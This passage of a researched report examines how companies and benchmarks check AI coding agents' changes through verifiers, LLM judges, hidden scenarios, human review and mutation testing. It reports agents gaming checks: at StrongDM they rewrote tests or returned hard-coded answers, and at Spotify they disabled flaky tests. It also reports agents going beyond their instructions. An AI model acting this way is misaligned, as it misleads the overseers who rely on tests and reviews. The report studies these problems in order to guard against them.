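The refining passes were supposed to remove such errors by comparing the specification with the existing code. This comparison can reveal a forgotten file or a function that works differently from what the plan assumes, but not everything the user wants from behaviour that does not exist yet. Only Abenhaïm knew what he wanted, and he skimmed the specification. If the agent misread his request, it could have repeated the mistake in the specification, the code and the new tests.

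Models also seem to be bad at finding this kind of error. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well an off-the-shelf model judges written requirements. The model consistently missed incorrect and unnecessary requirements and was unreliable at noticing incomplete ones, though it did better with ambiguous wording.

There are small signs that the frozen specification was imperfect. The final change touched 29 more files than the specification had listed, although some may have been routine additions. After the release, Abenhaïm changed his mind about one interface decision. Revising it only required editing one file and its tests, but an audit against the old decision would not have revealed the need for the revision.

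Abenhaïm describes the task as one in which no test could tell a correct program from an incorrect one, but his own requirement that a reopened panel look the same as one that never closed seems to make such a test possible. A tester could record a model's answer, including the timing of each piece, and play it to two panels, keeping one open while closing and reopening the other at random moments. The two displays should match at the end.

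The test could run thousands of times overnight and again after every later change, whereas the 17 passes checked the code only as it stood that week. It would catch lost or repeated words even if the mistake began in the specification. It would miss faults that affect both panels equally, and it could not show whether the stop button is in a sensible place. The agent wrote tests, but Abenhaïm does not describe one like this.

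## Company systems that check agents' changes: Spotify, OpenAI, StrongDM and RACER

Abenhaïm gave an agent one large task in a program that only he maintained. A large company may need the same small edit in thousands of programs, which belong to different teams and have tests of very different quality. Spotify, Meta and Stripe let agents write code without supervision, but they limit the kinds of change, have people approve the results, or both. OpenAI and StrongDM describe projects where agents write everything and nobody has to read it.

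### Spotify's checks before a pull request opens

Replacing a shared library at Spotify can mean editing thousands of code repositories. According to JDN's *Agents de code*, an engineer used to write one rule for the edit, and a script applied it everywhere. This worked for simple edits but not for those that depend on the surrounding code. Spotify therefore built Honk, a background coding agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude. By the time Spotify published *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), Honk had produced more than 1,500 pull requests.

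Part 3 of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, from December 2025, describes three ways these changes fail. The agent may produce no pull request, which is a minor annoyance because an engineer can make the edit by hand. It may open a pull request that fails the automatic checks, leaving an engineer to decide whether to fix the half-broken code. Spotify worries most about changes that pass the checks but do the wrong thing, because reviewers struggle to spot them among thousands of similar edits. The usual causes are a component with few tests, an agent that makes changes nobody asked for, and an agent that can't work out how to run the build and tests.

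Spotify checks agents' changes mainly with verifiers, small programs that format, build and test a component. The relevant verifiers switch on automatically. For example, the Maven verifier runs if a component's main folder contains `pom.xml`, the settings file for the Java build tool Maven. The agent has only a general command for checking its work and no information about which tools that command runs.

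Build output can be long, and a model can only process a limited amount of text at once, so many verifiers return only the relevant error messages when a check fails and a very short message when it succeeds. For example, if the agent calls a new library with the wrong type of value, it gets back the compiler error for that line, edits the line and checks again.

The agent can run the verifiers at any time, and they run automatically when it tries to finish. If one fails, no pull request opens and the user gets an error message, so engineers don't spend time reviewing a change that doesn't build. The verifiers are little help for a component with few tests, since wrong code can still build. In December 2025 they ran only on Linux machines with x86 processors, which ruled out Spotify's iPhone apps. JDN later reported that Honk can check its work with a build in Spotify's main testing system.

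### A judge with a 25% veto rate

Passing the verifiers is not enough, because some agents did more than they were asked. They reorganised code or disabled flaky tests, which pass and fail unpredictably. Disabling a test is worse than an ordinary mistake because it also weakens the check on every later change.

Spotify therefore added a language model as a judge. After the verifiers finish, the judge receives the original instructions and the changed lines, and decides whether the change is acceptable. Over thousands of sessions, it vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. After a veto, the agent corrected its course about half the time.

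"Acceptable" here means acceptable to the judge, and Spotify says it had not yet evaluated the judge. The veto rate therefore doesn't show how many bad changes the judge missed or how many good ones it rejected. Spotify could measure both by adding unrequested edits to some good changes and leaving others unchanged.

Like Abenhaïm's audits, the judge can't catch a mistake in the instructions. If an engineer asks for the wrong edit, the judge should approve every faithful copy of it, which could mean thousands across a large company. Missed faults would then come in clusters, since most instructions cause no faults and one might break hundreds of services in a day.

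Spotify also limits what the agent can do. It can read the relevant code, edit files and run the verifiers, but other software pushes the code and handles messages. The agent runs in a container with almost no access to surrounding systems. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do while it works, but they don't protect against a faulty change after it merges.

### What merges automatically at Spotify

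Spotify's December account mentions engineers who review agents' pull requests, but does not say that every pull request needs approval. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026), Singer, Spotify's head of technology and platforms, writes that the vast majority of Spotify's automated large-scale changes merge without approval once they pass safety checks. His statement covers a system that ran simple scripted edits for years before it used agents, and he gives no separate figure for agents' changes. He says agent-driven changes now include a Java migration across Spotify's backend services that took three days.

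This year, an automated upgrade of a dependency (outside code that a program relies on) passed Spotify's checks but failed in production and affected users. Singer does not say whether an agent wrote the upgrade. Spotify is strengthening its safeguards and its ability to undo changes, and it now schedules automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the code. The schedule doesn't require anyone to read a change, but people who know the service will be at work if a change breaks it.

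Singer also found that individual releases of the mobile app could look healthy while small regressions accumulated. Comparing each release only with the one before can miss this. If every release lengthened startup time by 1% and the alarm were set at 2%, startup could take 64% longer after fifty releases without triggering the alarm. A fixed limit on startup time would catch the decline. The problem becomes more pressing as changes become more frequent, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify now merges more than twice as many changes a month as before.

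Other companies may not get the same results from the same agent. The blog techtrenches.dev points out that Spotify had spent 15 years standardising its software and was already automating half of its pull requests before it added Claude. Spotify has also begun to use the agent for one-off changes, which can't be compared with a thousand similar edits. According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, engineers can now ask for a change in the middle of a Slack conversation and get back a pull request.

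The published benefits are mostly time savings. In part 4 of its series on Honk, Spotify estimates that one migration of thousands of data users to new datasets saved ten weeks of engineering work. Such savings don't measure how many of the migrated programs broke.

### RACER: permission by type of change

Meta restricts an agent called RACER to perfective maintenance, which means making working code easier to maintain. Mockus, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe its first nine months in *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale*. They chose perfective maintenance because the tasks are well defined, existing measurements show where they are needed, and nobody is waiting for the result. If an attempt fails, RACER can abandon it.

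Another reason to start with tidying code is that, like translating Bun, it should leave the code's behaviour unchanged, so the old version can serve as the oracle.

RACER looks for outdated or insecure code patterns, unused functions and variables, warnings from Meta's quality dashboards, and functions with high cyclomatic complexity, meaning many separate paths through the code. It turns each finding into a task, which a coding agent carries out by following a runbook, a structured prompt for that type of task. Engineers have written more than 500 runbooks. Each new runbook goes through a benchmark and then a limited trial before it becomes generally available, so RACER gains permission for one type of change at a time.

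The agent edits and compiles a complex function until its complexity falls or the attempt fails. A grader with fixed rules checks whether the change has solved the task, and a reviewing agent looks for poor style and bad patterns. Builds and tests also run, because a lower complexity score does not prove that the function still works. For example, if the web shop's discount function had a separate branch for gift cards, deleting that branch would simplify the function but produce wrong discounts.

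An engineer then reviews every change and can accept it, edit it, send it back to the agent or reject it. Meta already had software that recommends reviewers, but had to adapt it because an automated change has no human author. The adapted software uses past changes to find likely reviewers and considers how many changes each already has waiting. Mockus and colleagues call RACER autonomous because it chooses and carries out its own tasks, but they require human approval until they have more experience with it.

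That approval limits how much RACER can do. Engineers faced what the paper calls a "wall" of automated changes, and Meta responded by giving reviewers credit and creating dedicated review groups. Even so, changes that RACER started made up less than 1% of all merged changes in the months after its general release.

According to the paper, 35% of those merged changes contained no human edits, although the counts in one of its tables imply about 38%. The figure leaves out every change that engineers rejected, so it is not an acceptance rate. If engineers had rejected half of RACER's proposals, about 18% of all proposals would have merged without human edits. Mockus and colleagues don't report what share of proposals engineers accepted or what share of changes were later reverted.

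It would also help to know why engineers edited the other 65%. Removing the engineers would be dangerous if they were repairing faults that the tests had missed, but much less so if they were mostly improving function names.

Mockus and colleagues measured an outcome after the merge, the time engineers took to make later changes to files that RACER or people had tidied. The time fell for both groups of files, and by about 5% more for RACER's. They warn that RACER may have picked files that were easier to improve, and that working time does not directly measure defects.

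### Stripe's changes do have human reviewers

*Stripe Deploys 1,000+ Weekly AI-Generated Pull Requests With Minions* (2026) states that people reviewed all of the more than 1,000 pull requests a week that agents produced at the payments company Stripe. But the article opens by claiming that the agents "autonomously generate and merge" them, and some secondary accounts like this one suggest that Stripe has dropped human review.

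Stripe's article *Minions* confirms the later statement. People review the merged changes, which contain no human-written code. By part 2 of the article, Stripe was merging over 1,300 of these changes a week, still with human review. Cameron Bernhardt, an engineering manager at Stripe, also wrote that "all code is human-reviewed" in a post that InfoQ (2026) quotes.

A typical job starts when an engineer describes a task in Slack. The agent, called a minion, works on an isolated machine without access to real customer data or live services. Fixed program steps alternate with steps in which the agent makes its own decisions, so the agent can't skip the style checks, which take less than five seconds. Stripe's testing system then selects relevant tests from more than three million and applies automatic repairs to failures that have them. If tests still fail, the agent gets one more attempt,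 and after the second test run the code goes back to the engineer.

Stripe sets this limit to save time and money, but it also gives an agent fewer chances to happen upon wrong code that passes the tests. The engineer who requested the change looks at it, opens the pull request if it seems good, and asks another engineer to review it, so two people have a chance to notice if it breaks an unwritten rule. Stripe doesn't report how often they reject or correct a minion's work, or how many merged changes later fail.

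### OpenAI: human review is optional

An OpenAI team set out to build a product without writing any code by hand. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that three engineers, later seven, had OpenAI's agent Codex write about a million lines of code in five months and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product, and some outside testers tried it.

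People may review the pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews and revises the change until they all approve it. Agents often merge their own pull requests. The engineers choose the work, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcome.

Lopopolo says that anything the agent can't access "effectively doesn't exist" for it, so the team records decisions from chat threads and people's heads in the code repository. Where possible, it also enforces them with linters, programs that check code against fixed rules. One rule limits which parts of the product may depend on which others, and its error message includes instructions for the agent to fix a violation. Such rules help keep a million lines of code organised, but code that follows them can still produce wrong results, such as an incorrect discount.

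To find other faults, Codex can start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate it through a web browser, and read its logs and response times. Engineers can then set requirements such as a startup time below 800 milliseconds. This partly answers Roy's concern about monitoring speed automatically, although Lopopolo does not say that such limits apply to every merge.

Few checks can block a merge. When a test fails unpredictably, the team often deals with it in a follow-up run rather than delay the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents work this fast, corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work, but admits that the same policy would be irresponsible in a slower project. His argument holds for faults that someone notices and can undo, but not for a leak of private data, which a later correction cannot recall.

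Retrying an unpredictable test can also hide a real fault. Suppose a timing error makes a test fail in 30% of runs. A single run would catch the error 30% of the time, but a gate that accepts a pass on either of two runs would catch it only 9% of the time.

The agents wrote the product as well as its tests, linters, release tools and dashboards, so a single misunderstanding could affect all of this code. Users are a more independent check, provided they can recognise the fault.

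Codex also copied bad patterns already in the code. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they wrote down their principles and set agents to look for violations regularly. Most of the resulting repairs take a person less than a minute to review.

Lopopolo doesn't report how many defects or reverts there were. He writes that the product "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", so the team was aiming to repair failures quickly rather than avoid them all. He doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years, and he warns against expecting the same results without a similar investment in tools. OpenAI sells Codex, so it benefits from a favourable account. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, argues that such systems can capture only part of what experienced developers know, and should direct people's attention to where it matters most.

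### StrongDM: scenarios the agent cannot see

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, goes further and forbids human review. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says that people on the team he formed with two colleagues in July 2025 must not write or review code. StrongDM explains elsewhere that people still decide what the software should do, which situations it must handle and what limits it must respect.

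The team soon found that agents took shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test that expects "true", and an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to match its code. The team therefore writes "scenarios", which describe complete tasks from a user's point of view, and often stores them outside the code. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned a general pattern or only memorised examples.

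Suppose the web shop's visible test applies a 10% discount code to a $50 lamp and expects a price of $45. An agent could pass by writing a function that always returns 45. A hidden scenario might add a $50 gift card to the order and expect a total of $95. The agent can't write code to fit an answer it has never seen. But someone still has to know that the discount doesn't apply to gift cards and put that rule in a scenario.

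The scenarios also become less secret with use. If an agent gets a detailed explanation each time it fails a scenario, it gradually learns what the scenario contains. McCarthy doesn't say how much feedback the agents get. Holding back some scenarios for a final check and replacing them once they have influenced the code would keep the test independent for longer.

Spotify hides its verifiers from the agent only to keep the agent's task simple. The agent can still read and edit the tests in the code it is working on.

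Some of StrongDM's products use language models, so the same request can produce different results. A language model therefore assesses the scenarios, and the team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. This average can hide a scenario that always fails. If the team runs 50 scenarios equally often, and one always fails while the others always pass, satisfaction is 98%, the same as if every scenario failed one time in fifty. A gate should therefore set a separate minimum for each important scenario. McCarthy doesn't report StrongDM's scores or the score a change needs to pass.

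StrongDM's software works with outside services such as the login system Okta and the messaging service Slack. For testing, the team built simulated copies of Okta, Slack, Jira and three Google products. The copies reproduce the services' programming interfaces, including unusual cases. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them, faster than the real services would allow, and can test failures that would be too dangerous to cause in a live service.

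A copy can also be wrong. If an agent misunderstands how Okta handles an expired login and makes the same mistake in both the copy and the product, the scenario will still pass. The real service may also change after the team has copied it. Regularly sending the same harmless requests to the copy and the original would reveal many such differences. McCarthy doesn't mention such a comparison.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no human reviewed the code, wrote the test that approved it or built the copy used in the test. This makes it hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. StrongDM says that people define the scenarios, which answers part of the objection because somebody decided what to test. But deciding what to test is easier than making sure the test checks it. McCarthy publishes no data on faults that reached users.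 Willison saw a demonstration, which is evidence that the system can work, but not of how often it fails.

### What the companies have published

All the outcome data below come from the companies that run the systems. The RACER results appeared in a conference paper, but every author lists Meta as an affiliation. The only evidence that the checks at Stripe, OpenAI and StrongDM work is what each company says.

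| System | Permitted changes | Automated checks | Human approval | Published outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify's Honk | Mainly large migrations; now also individual requests | Formatting, builds, tests and a model that compares the change with its instructions | Most automated large-scale changes merge without it; share for agents not stated | Judge vetoed about 25% of sessions and half of those recovered; one automated upgrade failed in production |
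| Meta's RACER | Code improvements covered by a runbook | Builds, tests, fixed grading rules and a reviewing agent | Required for every change | 35% of merged changes had no human edits; no acceptance or revert rate |
| Stripe's minions | Tasks that engineers request | Style checks and selected tests, with at most two full test runs | Required for every change | Over 1,300 merges a week; no defect or revert rate |
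| OpenAI's Codex project | Everything in one product | Tests, linters, agent reviews and trials of the running product, but few blocking checks | Optional | About 1,500 merges in five months; no defect or revert rate |
| StrongDM's software factory | Everything in the team's products | Scenarios, often hidden from the agent, and simulated outside services | Forbidden at the level of code | None on defects or reverts |

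## Automatic dependency updates: how many faults a test suite notices

The automated upgrade that passed Spotify's checks and then failed in production is an example of an older kind of change that no one reads before it is merged. Most programs use libraries, packages of code that other people write and maintain. Bots such as GitHub's Dependabot and Renovate check for new library versions. When one appears, the bot opens a pull request that raises the version number, and the project's tests run with the new version. If the owners allow automatic merging, the update enters the shared code as soon as the tests pass.

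A pull request that updates a dependency may change a single line, while the new version of the library changes thousands. A reviewer who reads the pull request sees almost none of the code that could alter the program's behaviour. In practice, projects have for years relied on tests to decide whether to accept these updates, as they would for an agent's change that nobody had read.

A library's developers have usually tested each new version, although not necessarily the parts that a particular project needs. *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (2025) looked at ten libraries and 50 projects that depend on each. On average, only 32% of the projects used nothing but functions that the library's tests fully covered. The others had to rely at least partly on their own tests.

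### A line that runs but that no test checks

Programmers often judge tests by their coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. Coverage is easy to measure, but a line can run without any test checking its result. Here is a five-line function for the web shop:

```
def total(price, has_code, is_gift_card):
    amount = price
    if has_code and not is_gift_card:
        amount = price * 0.9
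    return amount
```

Suppose a function takes 10% off a price if the customer has a discount code and the item is not a gift card. Its only test calls it for a $50 lamp with a code and checks only that the program doesn't crash. That call runs every line, so line coverage is 100%.

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes one small change to the function, producing a faulty copy called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. The mutant is "killed" if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The tool then returns to the original code and plants a different fault. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

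The table shows five mutants and what happens as the programmer adds checks:

| Planted fault | Lamp with a code, result unchecked | Lamp with a code must cost $45 | A $50 gift card with a code must also stay at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 0.9 instead of multiplying | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Skip the discount line | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Change `and` to `or` | Survives | Survives | Killed |
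| Drop the gift card condition | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| Drop the `has_code` condition | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| **Mutation score** | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| **Line coverage** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last mutant gives everyone the discount, with or without a code. Its survival also shows that the suite needs a test that a lamp without a code costs $50. Coverage could not have shown this, because it was already 100% before the programmer checked any results.

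### A million faulty updates

In *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2022) applied this method to libraries to measure how reliable developers' tests are. In earlier research they cite, developers distrusted automatic updates, partly because they thought their own tests were unreliable.

The study started with 1,823 Java projects on GitHub that displayed a quality badge, treating the badge as a sign that a project had tests. It could measure coverage in 521 of them. For each project, it listed the library functions that the code appeared to call and recorded which of them ran during the tests. In the median project, the tests reached 58% of the calls to direct dependencies, the libraries that the project had chosen, but only 21% of the calls to indirect dependencies, the libraries that other libraries use.

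Hejderup and Gousios then created 1,122,420 artificial updates for 262 projects. Each contained a simple fault in a library function, such as a plus sign changed to a division sign or an "and" changed to an "or". On average, a project's tests detected 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones. A quarter of the projects detected at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies, but only an eighth did so for indirect ones.

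The researchers planted faults only in functions that the tests ran, so these rates don't cover functions the tests never ran. The tests still missed more than half of the faults, though they may not have run every faulty line.

Tests can't detect a fault in a function they never run. Mean coverage was 55% for direct dependencies and 26% for indirect ones, so tests might detect about 0.55 × 0.47 = 26% of faults in the code a project uses from direct dependencies, and 0.26 × 0.35 = 9% in the code it uses from indirect ones. These estimates are rough because projects with high coverage may also be better at detecting faults, which would raise the averages, and some of the calls that the tests never reached may never happen in real use.

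### Three hundred updates

Suppose a project merges 300 updates and 2% of them break something that it uses, the same illustrative rate as before. With escape rate p = r(1 − s), the results are:

| Where the faults are | Sensitivity s | Expected escapes in 300 updates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dependencies, with tests that just reach the top quarter | 80% | 1.2 | 70% |
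| Direct dependencies, functions that tests run | 47% | 3.2 | 96% |
| Indirect dependencies, functions that tests run | 35% | 3.9 | 98% |
| Direct dependencies, all functions in use | about 26% | 4.4 | 99% |
| Indirect dependencies, all functions in use | about 9% | 5.5 | over 99% |

Without tests, an expected six faults would get into the project unnoticed. An average test suite would catch nearly half of these at best, and hardly any if the faults are spread across all the indirect library code.

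The value of r is uncertain. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023) updated the outdated dependencies of 18,415 Java packages and found that 11.58% of the updates contained breaking changes that affected the package. At that rate and s = 47%, 300 updates would produce about 18 escapes. But some breaking changes, such as a removed function, stop the project from compiling, so the build detects them without any tests. The rate of breaking changes that only a test can detect is probably lower.

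Real faults may also be easier or harder to detect than planted ones, and Hejderup and Gousios acknowledge that their small edits are no substitute for actual regressions. A real update can change hundreds of lines. If it breaks a function completely, almost any test that uses the function will fail, so the tests would detect more than 47% of faults. But a library's developers have usually removed the obvious faults before they release a version. Those that remain may appear only with unusual inputs, and a project's tests would then detect fewer.

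In April 2020, Hejderup and Gousios spent one to four hours examining each of 22 Dependabot pull requests to see how tests handle real updates. They judged four of the updates unsafe, and the tests had passed on three of those. In one, Universal Media Server relied on a library function that measures how similar two pieces of text are, and the new version calculated the similarity differently. The project's maintainers confirmed this case, but the other three verdicts rest on the researchers' reading of the code. Four cases are also too few to estimate how often tests catch unsafe updates, since catching one in four is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

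The researchers also built Uppdatera, a tool that checks updates without running the program. It finds the library functions whose code has changed and works out whether the project can reach them. It flagged 74% of the planted faults in direct dependencies, 64% in indirect ones, and all four unsafe updates. It also flagged seven of the 15 safe updates, because it often can't tell a fault from harmless tidying. If it blocked every update it flagged, many good ones would need a human decision, so it would be more useful for choosing which updates to test further.

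### Google shows survivors to reviewers

A company can also run mutation testing on changes to its own code. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google does this for more than 24,000 developers. When a developer submits a change for review, the system picks changed lines that at least one test runs. It plants at most one fault per line, runs the relevant tests, and shows the developer and the reviewers some of the faults that the tests missed.

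Early on, developers considered 85% of these mutants useless. One such mutant changes the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could detect this change, but such a test would only hinder later improvements. Google's engineers used the feedback to write more than a hundred rules for code that the system should not mutate, such as logging and time limits. The share of mutants that developers found useful rose from 15% to 89%. In a sample of 5,000 changes, the rules and the limit of one mutant per line reduced the median number of mutants per change from 820 to 7.

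Across 776,740 changes, Google's system planted 16.9 million faults, and existing tests caught 87.5% of them. This is much higher than the 47% for Java libraries, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Google planted faults in its own code, only in lines that tests ran and that its rules had not excluded, whereas a project's tests usually run a library's code only while testing the project's own. Even on the company's own code, though, Facebook's tests missed more than half of 15,000 faults planted in a 2021 experiment, according to the newsletter Bashmatica.

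Google's system also depends on human reviewers, because a developer can merge a change without dealing with a surviving mutant unless a reviewer insists. A project without reviewers would need a different rule, such as requiring an agent to write a test for each useful surviving mutant before the change can merge.

### Meta's models write the faults and the tests

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system Meta used to protect users' privacy. ACH gives a language model a past privacy bug and some current code, and the model plants a similar bug in that code. If the existing tests miss the bug, a second prompt has a model check that the faulty version really behaves differently. A third prompt requests a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version. ACH then runs the test on both versions to confirm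 that it works, rather than relying on the model's judgment.

In late 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes (units of code) from products including WhatsApp and Instagram. ACH's model produced 9,095 altered versions of these classes that compiled and passed all the existing tests. ACH judged 4,660 of these versions to be real faults, and wrote 571 new tests that caught faults the existing tests had missed. Of the new tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a team that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded almost half of them.

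Engineers who reviewed 191 of the tests accepted 73%, but judged only 36% of the tests they rated to be relevant to privacy. ACH's tests caught about 15% of the mutants (planted faults), compared with 2.4% for an earlier Meta tool designed only to increase coverage. ACH used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and newer models may do better. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta is extending ACH to other kinds of fault and other programming languages.

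ACH adds tests to catch faults in future changes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attempt by Meta to write tests for a specific change just before it merges. Suppose an engineer edits the web shop's discount function to accept a second code. A model reads the change and its description, infers what the engineer wanted, and lists ways the edit could go wrong. For each risk, it plants a matching fault in a copy of the old version and writes a test that the old version passes and the faulty copy fails. The system then runs these tests on the engineer's new version.

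With this method, 7.9% of changes had at least one test that passed on the old version and failed on the new one. Such a failure may only mean that the engineer intended the new behaviour, so Meta uses fixed rules and language models to remove likely false alarms. This reduced the number of cases people had to examine by about 70%. In September and October 2025, the researchers asked engineers about 41 of the remaining failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production.

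Catching four serious bugs before they merged is a good result, especially as the engineers had submitted the changes in the normal way. But 33 of the 41 alarms were not confirmed as bugs, so a merge gate that blocked every change that raised an alarm would have stopped about four apparently acceptable changes for each faulty one. Engineers could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes because they knew what they had intended. Without the engineers, another oracle would have to decide which differences were deliberate.

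### What mutation scores miss

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Petrović and colleagues give the example of changing "the size equals 0" to "the size is at most 0", which has no effect because a collection can't have a negative size. These equivalent mutants make tests look worse than they are. When Foster and colleagues examined 381 of ACH's mutants by hand, 36% were equivalent, so even perfect tests could have killed only 64%. In many of the equivalent mutants, the model had only added a comment marking a bug and left the code unchanged.

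No program can identify every equivalent mutant, but simple steps remove many. ACH's model found 47% of them on its own, and the share rose to 96% when the researchers also stripped added comments and discarded identical copies. Equivalent mutants are unlikely to explain the low detection rates for Java libraries. Hejderup and Gousios left out types of edit that often produce them, and even if 15% of the planted faults had been equivalent, the detection rate for direct dependencies would rise only from 47% to 55%.

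Filtering can also make tests look better than they are. Google's rules exclude mutants that remove a cache, which stores results so the program doesn't have to recalculate them. Removing a cache slows the program without changing its answers, and developers don't expect ordinary tests to catch that. Excluding these mutants saves developers time, but a high mutation score then provides no evidence that the tests would catch a change that slows the product.

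Rerunning the tests for every mutant can also take a lot of computing time. A ten-minute test suite takes about 137 hours of machine time to run on 820 mutants, compared with 70 minutes on seven. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) describes a tool that wastes much of this time. If the tests still pass after the tool disables a line, they evidently don't check that line, but the tool tries every other variation of it anyway. Meta limits its just-in-time tests to changes that a model rates as risky, and runs them overnight on spare machines.

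Agents can write tests to catch the mutants that survive the existing suite. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% on small benchmark programs with this approach. As with the Kitchen Loop's canaries, however, only mutants the agent has not seen can show how sensitive the finished tests are.

Becker and colleagues cite decades of evidence that tests which catch small planted faults also tend to catch real ones. This helps only if the real fault breaks behaviour that the original code got right. If the discount function never had a condition excluding gift cards, a tool could not plant a fault by removing it, and the tests could catch every planted fault while the shop still discounted gift cards.

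A harmful addition can also leave the old behaviour intact. Hejderup and Gousios mention event-stream, a JavaScript library in which a malicious maintainer hid code for stealing bitcoin wallets, without users noticing. A project's tests check that the library still works, so they can pass even when it contains code like this. Mutations such as changing a plus sign to a minus sign don't produce that kind of fault, so a high mutation score would have been no reason to trust the update.

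## Experiments on long sequences of changes

Mutation testing measures how well tests catch a fault in a program that otherwise stays the same. But an agent that makes hundreds of changes has to work on code it has already changed. If each change leaves the code a little worse, the fraction of changes that introduce a regression, r, will rise, and equally sensitive tests will miss more regressions.

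Since late 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks to find out whether this happens. Agents do much worse on long stretches of development than on single tasks, and there are three possible explanations. Errors may accumulate, so that a fault from an early change causes later ones to fail. The code may become harder to change even while it still works. Or the later tasks may be harder, and the agent would have failed them even if it had started from perfect code.

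### Are the later tasks simply harder?

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the release notes for the next version of a Python project and asked them to make all the changes at once. The 48 tasks involved an average of 21 files each, and an agent succeeded only if every test passed, including those for existing behaviour. GPT-5 completed 21% of the tasks, compared with 65% of the single issues in a version of SWE-bench. GPT-5.4 completed 25%. GLM-4.7 had the highest reported score, about 40%, but it scored only 4% in a different agent program.

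The drop from 65% to 21% could happen even if agents' early edits did not cause later failures. An agent that gets each change right 65% of the time would get three independent changes all right 27% of the time, and four 18% of the time. Many SWE-EVO tasks are larger than that. The tasks that no model completed combined about 15 pull requests on average, while the easiest combined fewer than two. The tests also ran only on the finished version, so they can't show whether early edits caused later failures.

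*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided part of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, with 9 to 23 per project. Each milestone was a group of related changes with a common purpose. Unlike SWE-EVO, the study compared how agents did when they started each milestone from the project's real code at that point and when they built on whatever they had produced so far. After each milestone, the researchers tested a copy of the code. On average, 17 tests covered the new behaviour and 6,218 covered behaviour that should not have changed.

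On a score that combines new features with preserved behaviour, leading models got over 80% when they started each task from the project's real code. When they worked through the tasks in sequence, building on their own earlier changes, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21%. The tasks were the same in both cases, so task difficulty can't explain these drops. However, an agent working in sequence did so in one long session, and its software summarised or discarded older material to save space. Some of the drop may therefore come from this lost information rather than from the state of the code.

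### Errors that accumulate

The score has two parts. Recall is the share of the tests for new behaviour that the agent makes pass. Precision compares those repairs with the damage:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1).

Suppose an agent makes 10 of 17 new tests pass and breaks 18 old ones. Its recall is 59% and its precision is 11/29, or 38%. Both are close to the averages for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own agent program. The 18 broken tests are only 0.3% of 6,218, so a precision of 38% doesn't mean that most of the product has stopped working. But a merge gate that required every test to pass would block the change even if only one of them had broken.

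The agents added new features about as successfully late in the sequence as early on, but they preserved less and less of the existing behaviour. Deng and colleagues followed each test that Claude Opus 4.6 broke until the agent repaired it or the run ended. As the runs went on, a growing share of the failures came from earlier milestones. Some faults stopped later tests from running. Part of the decline comes from counting the same unrepaired fault against successive milestones.

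This is good evidence that errors accumulate when nothing forces the agent to repair them. The researchers' tests detected these failures, but the agent could move on to the next milestone anyway. The benchmark therefore measures how much agents break, not how much a merge gate would miss.

Agents also break things when they get the test results after every round. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) started agents on an old version of a Python project and gave them up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests of a version that was on average 233 days newer. In each round, one agent read the test failures and wrote up to five requirements, and a second agent changed the code to meet them. The original benchmark had 100 tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a release with 226.

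Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. If every task took 20 rounds and the rounds were independent, a model that avoided regressions in half its tasks would break something in about 3.4% of rounds, and one that avoided them in a quarter would break something in about 6.7%. The true rates are higher if many tasks ended early. A round isn't the same as a pull request, but these figures suggest that the 2% used in this report's examples is not pessimistic for changes that have not yet passed a merge gate.

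Chen and colleagues also found that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. This is weak evidence of a decline, since 20 coin tosses produce at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. The researchers suspect that agents meet the easy requirements first and then struggle with the hard ones. SWE-CI has no runs that start late tasks from good code, so it can't separate the effect of harder requirements from damage the agents did earlier.

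### Code that becomes harder to change

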